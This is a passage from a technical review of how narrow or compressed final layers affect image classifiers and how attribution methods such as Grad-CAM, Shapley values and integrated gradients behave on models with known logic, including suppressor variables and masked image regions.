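For all 100 classes, they cut the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 to ten filters, which left ten pooled features. This network needed a low temperature, which is equivalent to long feature vectors, to classify test images well. They also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a range of feature dimensions. Accuracy fell slowly as the dimension fell, roughly in step with the largest geometrically possible one-vs-rest distance. They published both results as graphs, without exact accuracies.

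Sbailò and Ghiringhelli inserted a narrow linear layer between a ResNet and its final layer and penalized the squared length of the features. They raised the penalty's strength by 5% with every pass through the training data, until it was a hundred million times its initial value. With 16 features in that layer, ResNet-18 scored 94.77% on CIFAR-10, against 94.50% without the extra layer and penalty. With 32 features, ResNet-50 scored 77.42% on CIFAR-100, against 77.22%. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the second difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The team also chose learning rates by their test accuracy, which can inflate all the scores. Even so, the narrow layer does not seem to have reduced accuracy.

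This is a milder restriction than the one in Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, because the ResNet still computes hundreds or thousands of numbers before the narrow layer. As a side effect, the penalty also pushed every feature close to one of two values, equally far above and below zero. Each class is then a pattern of pluses and minuses. Sixteen such features allow 65,536 patterns, far more than ten classes need, but two features would allow only four. Ten classes would need at least four such features, and 100 classes at least seven. Networks that place their classes on a polygon avoid this limit by using intermediate values.

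The same networks' predictions were much harder to change. On CIFAR-10, the smallest change found that altered the predicted label rose from 1.3% of the image's size to 73%. But the search followed the network's gradients, so it may have missed smaller changes if the collapsed features left those gradients close to zero.

Narrow layers have worked less well for faces. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) trained a face network several times, with different numbers of features, on photographs of 10,575 people. Performance on new people fell substantially as the number of features decreased, but it fell much less when they trained a wide network and compressed it afterwards. They cite an earlier explanation that a narrow layer restricts the flow of information to the classification layer, which makes the network harder to train.

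### Compressing a finished network

Compression can work because the features of a trained network don't fill the space available to them. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but an ant on it can move in only two. Researchers can measure this smaller number, called the intrinsic dimension, by counting the points within a small distance r of a given point, measured along the surface. The count grows as r² for a sheet and as r^m for an object with intrinsic dimension m.

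Gong and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of ResNet-34's 512 features at 19 on 100 ImageNet classes. The estimate ranged from 16 to 23 depending on how many neighbours of each point they used. Other networks give similar results. According to the review in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), the intrinsic dimension of the final features is at least ten times smaller than the number of features, and networks with a lower intrinsic dimension tend to be more accurate on new images.

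A simple projection may not be enough to reduce features to their intrinsic dimension, because the features can lie on a curved surface. Gong and colleagues instead trained a second network to reduce the 512 features in stages to 19, without using labels, while trying to preserve the distances between images. The loss of accuracy depended on the classifier used afterwards. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images closest to it, fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. A linear layer, the usual final step of a network, fell from 80.0% to 68.0%. Gong and colleagues give the nearest-neighbour figures in their abstract, but the linear-layer figures are a better guide to what a network with an ordinary final layer would lose.

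With more dimensions, even crude compression barely reduces accuracy. In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) compressed the features of trained networks by multiplying them by a random matrix, then trained a new linear layer on the compressed features. Random projections tend to preserve the distances between points if enough dimensions remain. For comparison, they also used a learned matrix and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of the features that vary most from image to image.

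| Network and data | Features | Random | PCA | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 2,048 (all) | 82.40% | | |
| | 512 | 81.20% | 81.30% | 80.56% |
| | 128 | 80.19% | 81.21% | 80.51% |
| Vision transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | 768 (all) | 94.02% | | |
| | 64 | 93.28% | 93.98% | 93.42% |

The first figure in each block is for the full set of features. The vision transformer, a classifier that compares patches of an image instead of sliding filters over it, lost almost no accuracy when PCA reduced its features to 64, although a regular simplex for 100 classes needs 99. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

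They conclude that networks need their width to find a good solution during training, not to represent it afterwards. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't test it, since they trained no narrow networks for comparison. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's results suggest that the final layer, at least, can be narrow during training too. Neither study comes close to two features, but Gong and colleagues' face experiments give some idea of how sharply accuracy can fall when few features remain. They measured the share of matching pairs of faces a system accepts when it wrongly accepts 0.1% of non-matching pairs. With all 512 features of one face network, the share was 96.74%. It was 96.80% with 128 principal components, 66.38% with 32 and 16.04% with ten, but their unfolding network reached 92.33% with ten.

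Dias, Tabb and Medeiros (2018), in *Apple Flower Detection using Deep Convolutional Networks*, compressed a network to two features with little loss in performance. Their detector divided orchard photographs into small regions, computed 4,096 features for each and decided whether the region contained flowers. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flowers found with the share of detections that are correct. The best score was 92.1%, with 23 principal components. Two components gave 91.4% and one gave 90.4%. The network's own final layer, which used no compression, scored 90.6%. Compared with the 23-component version, the two-component version missed four more of the 1,719 flower regions and raised 19 more false alarms in the 40,711 regions without flowers.

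But this task has only two classes, and in theory one feature is enough to separate them. Dias and colleagues had also tuned the network to recognise flowers before they compressed it. They used a support vector machine that can produce curved boundaries instead of a linear final layer, so even with two features the decision rule was more complicated than a straight line.

Whether compressed features still count as pooled features depends on how the network pools and compresses them. With average pooling, a linear projection of the features gives the same numbers as averaging weighted sums of the response maps, because averaging is linear. Class activation maps therefore still break down the logit exactly. This doesn't hold for maximum pooling. If two filters have responses of (4, 0) and (0, 4) at two positions, the sum of their maxima is 8, but the maximum of the summed map is 4. The equivalence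 also fails for Gong and colleagues' unfolding network, even with average pooling, because that network isn't linear.

### Keeping a few features

Each feature in a linear projection mixes all the original ones. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) selected features instead, partly because selection preserves any meaning the features already have. They started from a ResNet-50 with 2,048 average-pooled features. An algorithm repeatedly fitted a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights and selected the most useful new feature, until it had 50. The team then fitted a sparse final layer, in which most weights are zero, that used at most five features per class on average. Finally, they fixed this layer and retrained the rest of the network to suit it.

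| Data set | Classes | All 2,048 features | 50 features, before retraining | 50 features, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.1% | 44.8% | 72.8% |
| North American birds (NABirds) | 555 | 84.4% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| Birds (CUB-2011) | 200 | 86.6% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Cars | 196 | 93.6% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% |

On ImageNet, retraining raised accuracy by 28 percentage points. The 50 selected features were not good enough until retraining changed them, which weakens the argument that selection preserves their meaning. Most of the accuracy loss comes from the small total number of features rather than sparsity. With all 2,048 features available but still only about five per class, the retrained network scored 76.7%, slightly better than the original.

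Five features can be chosen from fifty in over two million ways, so each of 1,000 classes can easily have its own set. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that accuracy declined slowly as they removed features, then dropped steeply once the number of features fell below a threshold. The threshold differed between data sets, and they could not predict it.

Random selection needs many more features. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that a random group of neurons from the last hidden layer can predict the network's output, with an error that falls as one over the square root of the group's size. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many neurons. This result holds only for wide layers and large groups, so it gives no reason to expect two randomly chosen features to predict the output well.

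### Whether a small final layer makes a network understandable

In an ordinary ResNet-50, each logit is a sum of 2,048 terms, which is too many for anyone to follow. Designers of small, sparse layers try to solve this problem. Norrenbrock and colleagues aimed for five terms because the psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Their ImageNet model has around 5,000 non-zero weights in its final layer, compared with about two million in the original. It uses only 50 features in total, so an expert can also study each one. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite a study by Wong and colleagues, who found that people understood a model's actual decision process more accurately when its final layer was sparse.

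A layer with two features is simpler still. A plot of the plane shows the final rule completely: which class scores highest at each point, which comes second and how close an image is to a boundary. In their four-class experiment, Jiang and colleagues chose the eight weights of the final rule before training began. All the learning took place in the other layers of ResNet-18, which have about 11 million weights, and the eight known weights don't explain how those layers distinguish a cat from a dog.

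Training the final layer may not add much. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues replaced its weights with a running average of each class's features, and accuracy was about the same.

The two features may not mean anything individually either. If we rotate the plane, turning the features and the weights by the same angle, every logit stays the same. Take an image with features (1, 0) and a class with weights (1, 0). The first feature contributes 1 to the logit and the second contributes 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both vectors are about (0.71, 0.71), and each feature contributes ½. The two networks make identical predictions for every image, so nothing in their behaviour favours one pair of features over the other. (If the features come straight out of a ReLU, the network can't rotate them freely, because they have to stay above zero.)

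Sparsity helps more here than a low dimension alone. Rotating a sparse layer would make most of its zeros nonzero, so a preference for zeros singles out particular features, though a person won't necessarily recognise them.

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared features with attributes that people had labelled in the CUB-2011 bird photographs, such as "red wing". For each feature and attribute, they took the feature's average over images with the attribute, subtracted its average over images without it, and divided by the feature's full range. If a feature runs from 0 to 10 and averages 5 for birds with needle-shaped bills and 2 for other birds, the score is 0.3. In their example model, some features matched colours and one matched needle-shaped bills, while others matched no attribute in particular. The final layer used the needle-bill feature for all four species in which more than 30% of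 the photographs had that label. In a model for aircraft, where no such labels existed, they identified a feature by hand as "four engines".

These matches are correlations. If the four needle-billed species also share a body shape, a feature that responds to the body would get a high score for the bill. With 50 features and five per class, the average feature also helps to identify about 100 ImageNet classes, which one simple concept is unlikely to do. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can combine several aspects of an image, that a human concept may correspond to a mixture of features, and that matching every feature to a concept is still difficult.

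Another option is to train the features on human concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled attributes and then derives the class from them. In Norrenbrock and colleagues' comparison on CUB-2011, such a model with 112 attributes scored 76.8%, against 84.0% for their 50 unlabelled features. They also cite two studies which suggest that the attribute predictions carry extra information about the class when both steps are trained together, so a feature called "red wing" may encode more than whether the wing is red.

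Norrenbrock and colleagues masked parts of a photograph and observed how a feature changed, to find out what it responds to in that image. This is an explanation method closely related to occlusion, and it needs checking as much as any other. The response map behind a pooled feature is more direct, since it shows exactly how much each position added to the average. But in a deep network, each position in the last maps depends on a large part of the photograph, and the map doesn't show which pixels in that part caused the response.

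## Explanations worked out exactly on two-feature models

When a person chooses both the filters and the final layer of a two-feature classifier, we know exactly what it computes and can work out its attributions by hand. For example, suppose an image has 16 pixels, of which five are red, three are green and eight are black. Each pixel's red and green values are (1, 0) if it is red, (0, 1) if it is green and (0, 0) if it is black. One filter copies the red value of each pixel and the other copies the green value. Pooling then turns the two response maps into two features, r and g. The baseline is an all-black image.

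### Average pooling, where the methods agree

Average pooling gives r = 5/16 and g = 3/16. Let the logit for the class "more red than green" be r − g, which is 1/8 for this image. In terms of the pixels,

r − g = (1/16) · Σ_i (R_i − G_i)

where R_i and G_i are the red and green values of pixel i. Every pixel enters the sum separately and with a fixed weight, so five of the attribution methods agree.

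The gradient is 1/16 for each red value and −1/16 for each green value. Input times gradient multiplies these by the pixel values, which gives +1/16 to each red pixel, −1/16 to each green pixel and 0 to each black one. Integrated gradients give the same attributions because the gradient is constant between the baseline and the image. Shapley values also match, because switching on a red pixel always adds 1/16 and switching on a green pixel always subtracts 1/16, whichever pixels are already on. Occlusion switches pixels off instead, so blackening one red pixel lowers the logit from 2/16 to 1/16, and blackening one green pixel raises it to 3/16. The class activation map is 1 at red pixels, −1 at green pixels and 0 elsewhere. The logit is the average of this map, so each position contributes a sixteenth of its value. The attributions add up to the logit, 5/16 − 3/16 = 2/16.

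Ancona and colleagues prove that input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion give the same result on every linear model if the baseline is zero. With that baseline, LIME without a penalty also gives this result if each pixel is its own patch, because LIME's linear model can fit a linear function exactly.

Two methods still differ, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. The gradient has the same size, 1/16, for both values of every pixel, including the black ones, because turning a black pixel slightly red would also raise the logit. Grad-CAM gives 1/16 to the red pixels but 0 to the green ones because it discards negative totals. Both results are calculated correctly, but the gradient measures sensitivity, while Grad-CAM shows only evidence in favour of the class.

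The attributions depend on the baseline even in this simple case. If the baseline is an all-red image, each red pixel gets 0, each green pixel −1/8 and each black pixel −1/16. These add up to −7/8, the difference between this image's logit of 1/8 and the all-red image's logit of 1. With the black baseline, the attributions explain why the logit is above 0, and with the red one they explain why it is below 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, treats this dependence as correct behaviour, and as a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present a baseline-dependent attribution as the only possible one.

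### Maximum pooling, where they disagree

The next model uses maximum pooling instead of average pooling and outputs ReLU(r + g − 1). If every colour value is 0 or 1, r is 1 when the image contains any red pixel and g is 1 when it contains any green pixel. The output is therefore 1 if both colours are present and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for our image and 0 for the black baseline, so the difference to explain is 1.

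When several pixels tie for the maximum, the maximum has no single gradient. The calculations below divide the gradient equally among the tied pixels.

Occlusion gives every pixel zero, because if we blacken one red pixel, four others remain and r is still 1. The same is true of the green pixels. If we blacken all five red pixels together, the output falls to 0, so red as a group gets 1. Green as a group also gets 1, for a total of 2. Ancona and colleagues found a similar dependence on patch size in a photograph, where occlusion picked out the main subject only with larger patches.

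Input times gradient also produces a total of 2. Since r + g − 1 is above zero, the ReLU passes the gradient on unchanged, and the output has a gradient of 1 with respect to each feature. Each red pixel gets 1/5 and each green pixel 1/3, so each colour gets 1. The total is twice the output of 1 because it leaves out the constant −1, which belongs to no pixel.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the image brightens gradually from black. At a fraction α of full brightness, both features equal α and the output is ReLU(2α − 1), which is zero until α reaches ½. Above that, the gradient with respect to each feature is 1, so its average over the whole path is ½. Each red pixel therefore gets an attribution of 1/10 and each green pixel 1/6.

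For Shapley values, we switch the pixels on in a random order. The output jumps from 0 to 1 when the second colour appears, and the pixel that completes the pair gets full credit for the jump. Black pixels change nothing, so only the order of the eight coloured pixels matters. A green pixel comes first in 3/8 of the orders, so a red pixel completes the pair in those orders and a green pixel does in the other 5/8. The red pixels therefore share 3/8, or 3/40 each, and the green pixels share 5/8, or 5/24 each.

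LIME's scores depend on its settings. With no penalty and equal weight on all on-off patterns, a pixel's score is the share of patterns in which switching it on completes the pair. For a red pixel, the other four red pixels must be off (1/16 of the patterns) and at least one green pixel must be on (7/8), which gives 7/128. For a green pixel, the other two green pixels must be off (1/4) and at least one red pixel must be on (31/32), which gives 31/128.

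Finally, Grad-CAM averages each filter's gradient over all 16 positions. The average is 1/16 for both filters, so every coloured pixel gets 1/16.

| Method | Each red pixel | Each green pixel | All red | All green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one colour at a time | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
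| Integrated gradients | 1/10 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 3/40 | 5/24 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 7/128 | 31/128 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1/16 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 1/2 |

Shapley values assign more attribution to the rarer colour. With 50 red pixels and one green pixel, the green pixel would get 50/51 of the total attribution. Grad-CAM assigns more in total to the more common colour, because each coloured pixel gets the same amount. Integrated gradients treat the colours equally, as the rule does.

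### What a known function leaves open

We know everything about this network, and we still have several defensible attributions. They differ because of choices that the function doesn't settle.

Shapley values depend on which units receive credit. If the units are the two colours instead of the 16 pixels, red comes first in half the orders and green in the other half, so each gets ½. Neither version is more faithful to the network. The ½ reflects the symmetry of the rule, while the 3/8 and 5/8 reflect how many pixels of each colour this image has.

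The route from the baseline to the image is another choice. Sundararajan and colleagues describe path methods, which add up gradients along any route on which inputs only move towards their final values. If we brighten all the red pixels first and then all the green ones, green gets the entire 1 and red gets nothing. The straight line used by integrated gradients is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Shapley values average over many paths and satisfy the same axioms, so the axioms don't determine this choice either.

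Changing the baseline has a larger effect. With an all-red baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute the entire 1 to green, because only green is missing from the baseline.

Integrated gradients also depend on the network's outputs for dim images. A second network, which computes min(r, ReLU(2g − 1)), gives the same output as the first on every image whose colour values are all 0 or 1. As the image brightens from black, ReLU(2g − 1) is smaller than r until the very end, so it alone determines the output, and integrated gradients give green 1 and red 0. Shapley values stay at 3/8 and 5/8 because they use only images in which each pixel is fully on or off. After training a network on designed data, a researcher usually knows only the rule "both colours present", which isn't enough to tell which of these networks they have.

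Full knowledge of a network's logic therefore determines one correct attribution only once someone has specified the question, including the baseline and the units.

Some definitions don't divide credit among the inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) uses logic to classify inputs as relevant or irrelevant. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and minimal if removing any input would lose that guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In our image, the minimal sufficient sets are the 15 pairs of one red and one green pixel. All eight coloured pixels are therefore relevant and all eight black ones irrelevant, but this classification doesn't rank the coloured pixels.

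Other results are errors however we divide the credit, as long as the attribution is meant to describe the network's computation:

- **Credit for an input that the function ignores.** If the pixels also had a blue value, neither filter would read it, and any score for it other than zero would be wrong.
- **No credit for the only difference.** If the image differs from the baseline in one input and the output differs too, that input must be responsible. Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom, and the plain gradient violates it wherever the output has levelled off.
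- **Different scores for interchangeable pixels.** Swapping two red pixels changes neither the image nor the output. Software that assigns the whole gradient to one of the tied pixels creates a difference that the network doesn't contain.
- **Shares that don't add up.** Two scores of 1 can't be shares of an output of 1, although they can correctly report that the output needs each colour.

The zeros from single-pixel occlusion correctly show that no single pixel is necessary for this output, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that no pixel contributed.

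### An input that cancels noise

A function with two inputs and no ReLU has caused a longer dispute. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives it in its simplest form:

x_1 = s + d, x_2 = d, prediction = x_1 − x_2 = s

Here s is the signal that determines the label, and d is noise unrelated to it. The second input, x_2, contains only noise, so it can't predict the label by itself, but subtracting it from the first input leaves exactly the signal. An input like x_2 is called a suppressor variable. For example, one feature in a two-feature classifier might respond to both an object and the brightness of the scene, and the other to brightness alone.

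Let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is right 84% of the time if it predicts from the sign of x_1 alone, and always right if it also uses x_2.

Two cases with s = 1 get the same prediction even if the noise d differs. If d = 2, the inputs are x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 2. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give x_1 a score of 3 and x_2 a score of −2. If d = −2, the inputs are x_1 = −1 and x_2 = −2, and the scores are −1 and 2. The sign of x_2's score depends entirely on the noise.

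*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on which methods credit suppressors. Much of it comes from Wilming and colleagues (2023), who derived the attributions mathematically for a slightly harder example. There, both inputs contain noise with correlation c and standard deviations s_1 and s_2, and only x_1 also contains the signal. The best linear classifier gives x_2 a weight of −c·s_1/s_2 for every unit of weight on x_1. If c = 0.8 and s_2 is one fifth of s_1, that weight is −4, so the input that carries no information about the label has four times the weight, in magnitude, of the one that does.

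Wilming and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations (which look for input changes that would alter the prediction) all assign importance to x_2. Kindermans and colleagues had earlier shown the same for the gradient and for two methods that pass the output back layer by layer. Haufe and colleagues' list also includes two older statistical tools, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, and the deletion tests researchers use to score explanations. Removing x_2 makes the classifier less accurate, so a method that highlights x_2 counts as faithful under a deletion test.

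Shapley values can depend on how the calculation treats missing inputs. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that one version in Wilming and colleagues' analysis gave the suppressor a value of zero, but only in that example and with a specific approximation.

#### Why credit for x_2 may mislead

Haufe and colleagues argue that people use attributions to draw conclusions about the label, and that giving importance to a suppressor doesn't support any such conclusion. They propose a minimum condition called the statistical association property, which requires that a method give an input importance only if that input is statistically associated with the label.

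One example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. An attribution method then highlights age, and a doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may reject a sound model. A researcher looking for causes could waste an experiment on age. In hiring, a model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another input, but a model that discriminates could produce the same attribution score.

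They also question whether the model "uses" x_2 at all. If the noise d rises by 1, x_1 and x_2 both rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same. The prediction is statistically independent of x_2. To see x_2 affect the output, someone has to edit x_2 in the data and leave x_1 alone, which may create a combination that never occurs in the world.

Even a simple model's weights can be misread. The weights 1 and −1 fully describe this model, but a reader who takes them as measures of importance will wrongly conclude that x_2 is as informative as x_1. A network's final step is easy to see when it is a linear layer with two features, but its weights don't show whether a feature supplies information about the class or removes noise from the other feature.

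#### Why the credit may be correct

The case for crediting x_2 is that the formula contains it, so changing x_2 while x_1 stays fixed changes the output by the same amount. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, support this view in a related debate about Shapley values. To remove an input from the calculation, software has to fill in other values for it, drawn either independently of the remaining inputs or from values that tend to occur with them. Janzing and colleagues argue for drawing them independently, because this breaks the correlations between inputs and so isolates what the model does with each one.

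Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether Shapley values should account for correlations between inputs depends on the purpose of the explanation. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked inputs to their averages, one after another, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking ignored correlations than when it accounted for them. Ignoring correlations therefore suits an applicant who wants a different decision from the bank's model, because the applicant needs to know which inputs affect the model's prediction.

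Their other experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Shapley values that account for correlations found more of the 40 genes. The trained model used only a few genes from each correlated group, and these Shapley values spread the credit over the whole group. However, they can also give credit to an input that isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, and these Shapley values still gave body mass index importance because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference.

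Shapley values that respect correlations still give credit to the suppressor, x_2. In the two-input example, x_2 alone carries no information about s, so it gets no credit when it comes first. When it comes second, it gets the difference between s and the best guess from x_1, and its Shapley value is half of that difference. If s = 1 and d = 2, then x_1 = 3 already strongly indicates the right label, and x_2 gets only 0.002. If d = −2 instead, then x_1 = −1 indicates the wrong label, and x_2 gets 0.88 of the total of 1. This credit is reasonable in that x_2 corrected the guess, but it still goes to an input unrelated to the label.

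Using a suppressor does not make the model faulty. *Feature salience* (2026) considers image classifiers that use a watermark only to cancel unwanted variation. Correcting such a classifier is unnecessary and might reduce its accuracy. The paper adds that attributions alone can't distinguish it from a faulty classifier that has learned to predict the label from the watermark.

#### Methods that give x_2 nothing

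Haufe and colleagues' Pattern approach satisfies their condition by relating the model's output to each input separately. In the two-input example, the output s varies with x_1 but not with x_2, so their scores are 1 and 0.

Looking at inputs one at a time has its own blind spot. Martin and Haufe illustrate it with a label equal to x_1 · x_2. If both inputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither alone says anything about the product, although the two together determine it. (Their paper states the example for values of 0 and 1, where it fails, because x_1 = 1 then raises the expected product from ¼ to ½.)

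Their alternative, cc-Shapley, uses knowledge of causes. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading depends on both the carbohydrates eaten and diabetes:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

Here C is carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 if a patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is about 66% if C is 60 but 0.3% if C is 100, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective. Martin and Haufe's version treats the other inputs as if an experimenter had set them, which cuts their links to their usual causes. A glucose level set this way doesn't depend on breakfast or diabetes, so C gets no credit.

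Martin and Haufe's method requires a diagram of what causes what, which observations alone generally don't provide. It also defines scores from the expected value of the label, not from the output of a particular network, so two networks that use the same inputs in different ways would get the same scores.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions, and Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation. For example, a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, which would include x_2. A test on a network with known logic is about the network, so the model-based answer is appropriate. By that standard, x_2 should receive credit, and a benchmark such as XAI-TRIS, which treats credit for suppressors as an error, is testing whether a method finds informative inputs. But Haufe and colleagues are right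 that a single number per input can't show whether the input informs the prediction or removes noise from another input, and many users will assume that it informs the prediction.

### Image regions that the network cannot see

A suppressor is an input that the network uses even though it contains no information about the label. The opposite case is an input that contains a lot of information about the label but can't affect the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network with inputs of this second kind and showed that most methods based on class activation maps highlight them.

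The 16-pixel image shows the cause. Without the pooling, the final layer can give a weight of 1/8 to each red response in the top half of the image and 0 to each one in the bottom half. If three of the five red pixels are in the top half, the output is 3/8, and the two in the bottom half can't affect it. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all 16 positions, which gives 1/16, so each of the five red pixels gets a score of 1/16. HiResCAM, a variant by Draelos and Carin, instead multiplies each response by the gradient at its own position. It gives 1/8 to each of the three upper red pixels and 0 to the other two, and these scores add up to the output.

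Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a general result for a small network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, local maximum pooling and one linear layer. The pooling takes the maximum of each small block, so the linear layer still receives an h′ by w′ map from each filter. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of these maps to zero and drew all the other weights at random from a normal distribution with variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the average Grad-CAM score at any position is at least

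[(V − 20)/√V] · √(h′w′/(16π)) · [τ²/(hw)] · |m|

where h and w are the height and width of the response maps before pooling, and |m| is the length of the list of pixel values that the filter sees at that position. The bound is above zero wherever the image isn't completely black, and it is the same in the half that the network can't see as in the half that it can.

The theorem applies only to untrained networks. Their random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum of responses at each position is too. Grad-CAM replaces the negative sums with zero, which makes the average positive. The proof therefore shows that Grad-CAM can give positive scores to the unseen half, but not that these scores remain after training.

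To find out, the team modified VGG-16. They removed the last pooling layer, so that the first fully connected layer received 256 response maps of 14 by 14, and permanently set that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of each map to zero. Each position in these maps responds to a large area of the image, so the top five rows can still be influenced by pixels some way below the matching part of the image. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, 24% of its area, cannot influence the output.

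The masked network still classified images reasonably well. After training on ImageNet, its most likely label was correct for 66.5% of test images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the drop was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the unseen strip. To score how much of each heat map fell in the strip, they took the square root of the sum of the squared values there, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map.

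| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The Opti-CAM figures come from a shorter version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*. Because of the squaring, an even heat map would score 49, not 24. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 means that the strip held only about 5% of the map's total squared value, so its maps were far from even. EigenCAM did slightly worse than an even map. But the correct score is zero for every method, since no change to these pixels can alter the output.

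The lower animal belongs to the same class as the upper one, so it is associated with the label. A heat map that highlights it would therefore satisfy Haufe and colleagues' condition and look sensible to a person. People can detect the error only because the researchers had blocked the connection. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Grad-CAM also passes a well-known check by Adebayo and colleagues, which tests whether randomizing the network's weights changes the heat maps.

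HiResCAM's perfect score doesn't mean its maps are accurate pixel by pixel. It gives zero to all nine masked rows of the response maps, which lie over roughly the bottom 144 pixel rows of the image. About 90 of those pixel rows can still influence the output through the unmasked positions above them. HiResCAM leaves most of that area dark, but this doesn't lower its score because the test only counts highlights in the bottom 54 rows.

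When later layers treat positions differently, Grad-CAM can credit a position that the final layer ignores. With global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient of a logit is the same at every position of a response map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide and neither makes this error. A two-feature classifier therefore avoids the error with average pooling, but not with maximum pooling. With responses of 0, 0, 2 and 6, the third does not affect the maximum, but if the feature's weight is positive, Grad-CAM still gives the third position a third as much credit as the fourth.

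## Tests on networks trained on data with a known rule

Most researchers who want a ground truth design the data rather than the network. They train an ordinary network on examples labelled by a known rule, then check whether each explanation method assigns importance to the input features that the rule uses. This works for networks too large to analyse by hand, as long as they have learned the intended rule.

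Few of these tests require an exact attribution, because two networks that both follow the rule "both colours present" can have different correct attributions. The tests usually check only whether the method attributes the output to the right part of the input.

### Questions about rendered scenes

In an early example, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek trained a network to answer questions about computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. They controlled both the scene and the question, so they knew which object the answer depended on. The dataset has 10,000 images and 140,000 questions, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Samek works.

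One of their scores takes a method's top-ranked pixels, as many as the object contains, and reports the share that lie inside the object. Over all correctly answered questions, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, averaged 0.72, and integrated gradients averaged 0.53. Samek, one of the test's designers, helped to develop LRP. Much of LRP's lead came from small objects. On objects of more than 1,000 pixels, LRP scored 0.73 and integrated gradients scored 0.65.

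Arras and colleagues scored the methods against two versions of the ground truth, one with only the object the question is about and one with all the objects in the scene. Both are reasonable, because a network may have to look at several objects to find the right one.

### Tetris shapes in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used simpler pictures and harder rules. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels of background with one or two tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from the game Tetris. Let s be the pattern of the shape (1 inside, 0 outside, with blurred edges), n the background, and α a number that sets how visible the shape is. Each pixel then has one of two values:

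x = α·s + (1 − α)·n, or x = (1 − α·s)·n

The first formula adds the shape to the background. The second weakens the background wherever the shape is. There are four tasks:

- **Linear.** One class has a T near the top left corner and the other has an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
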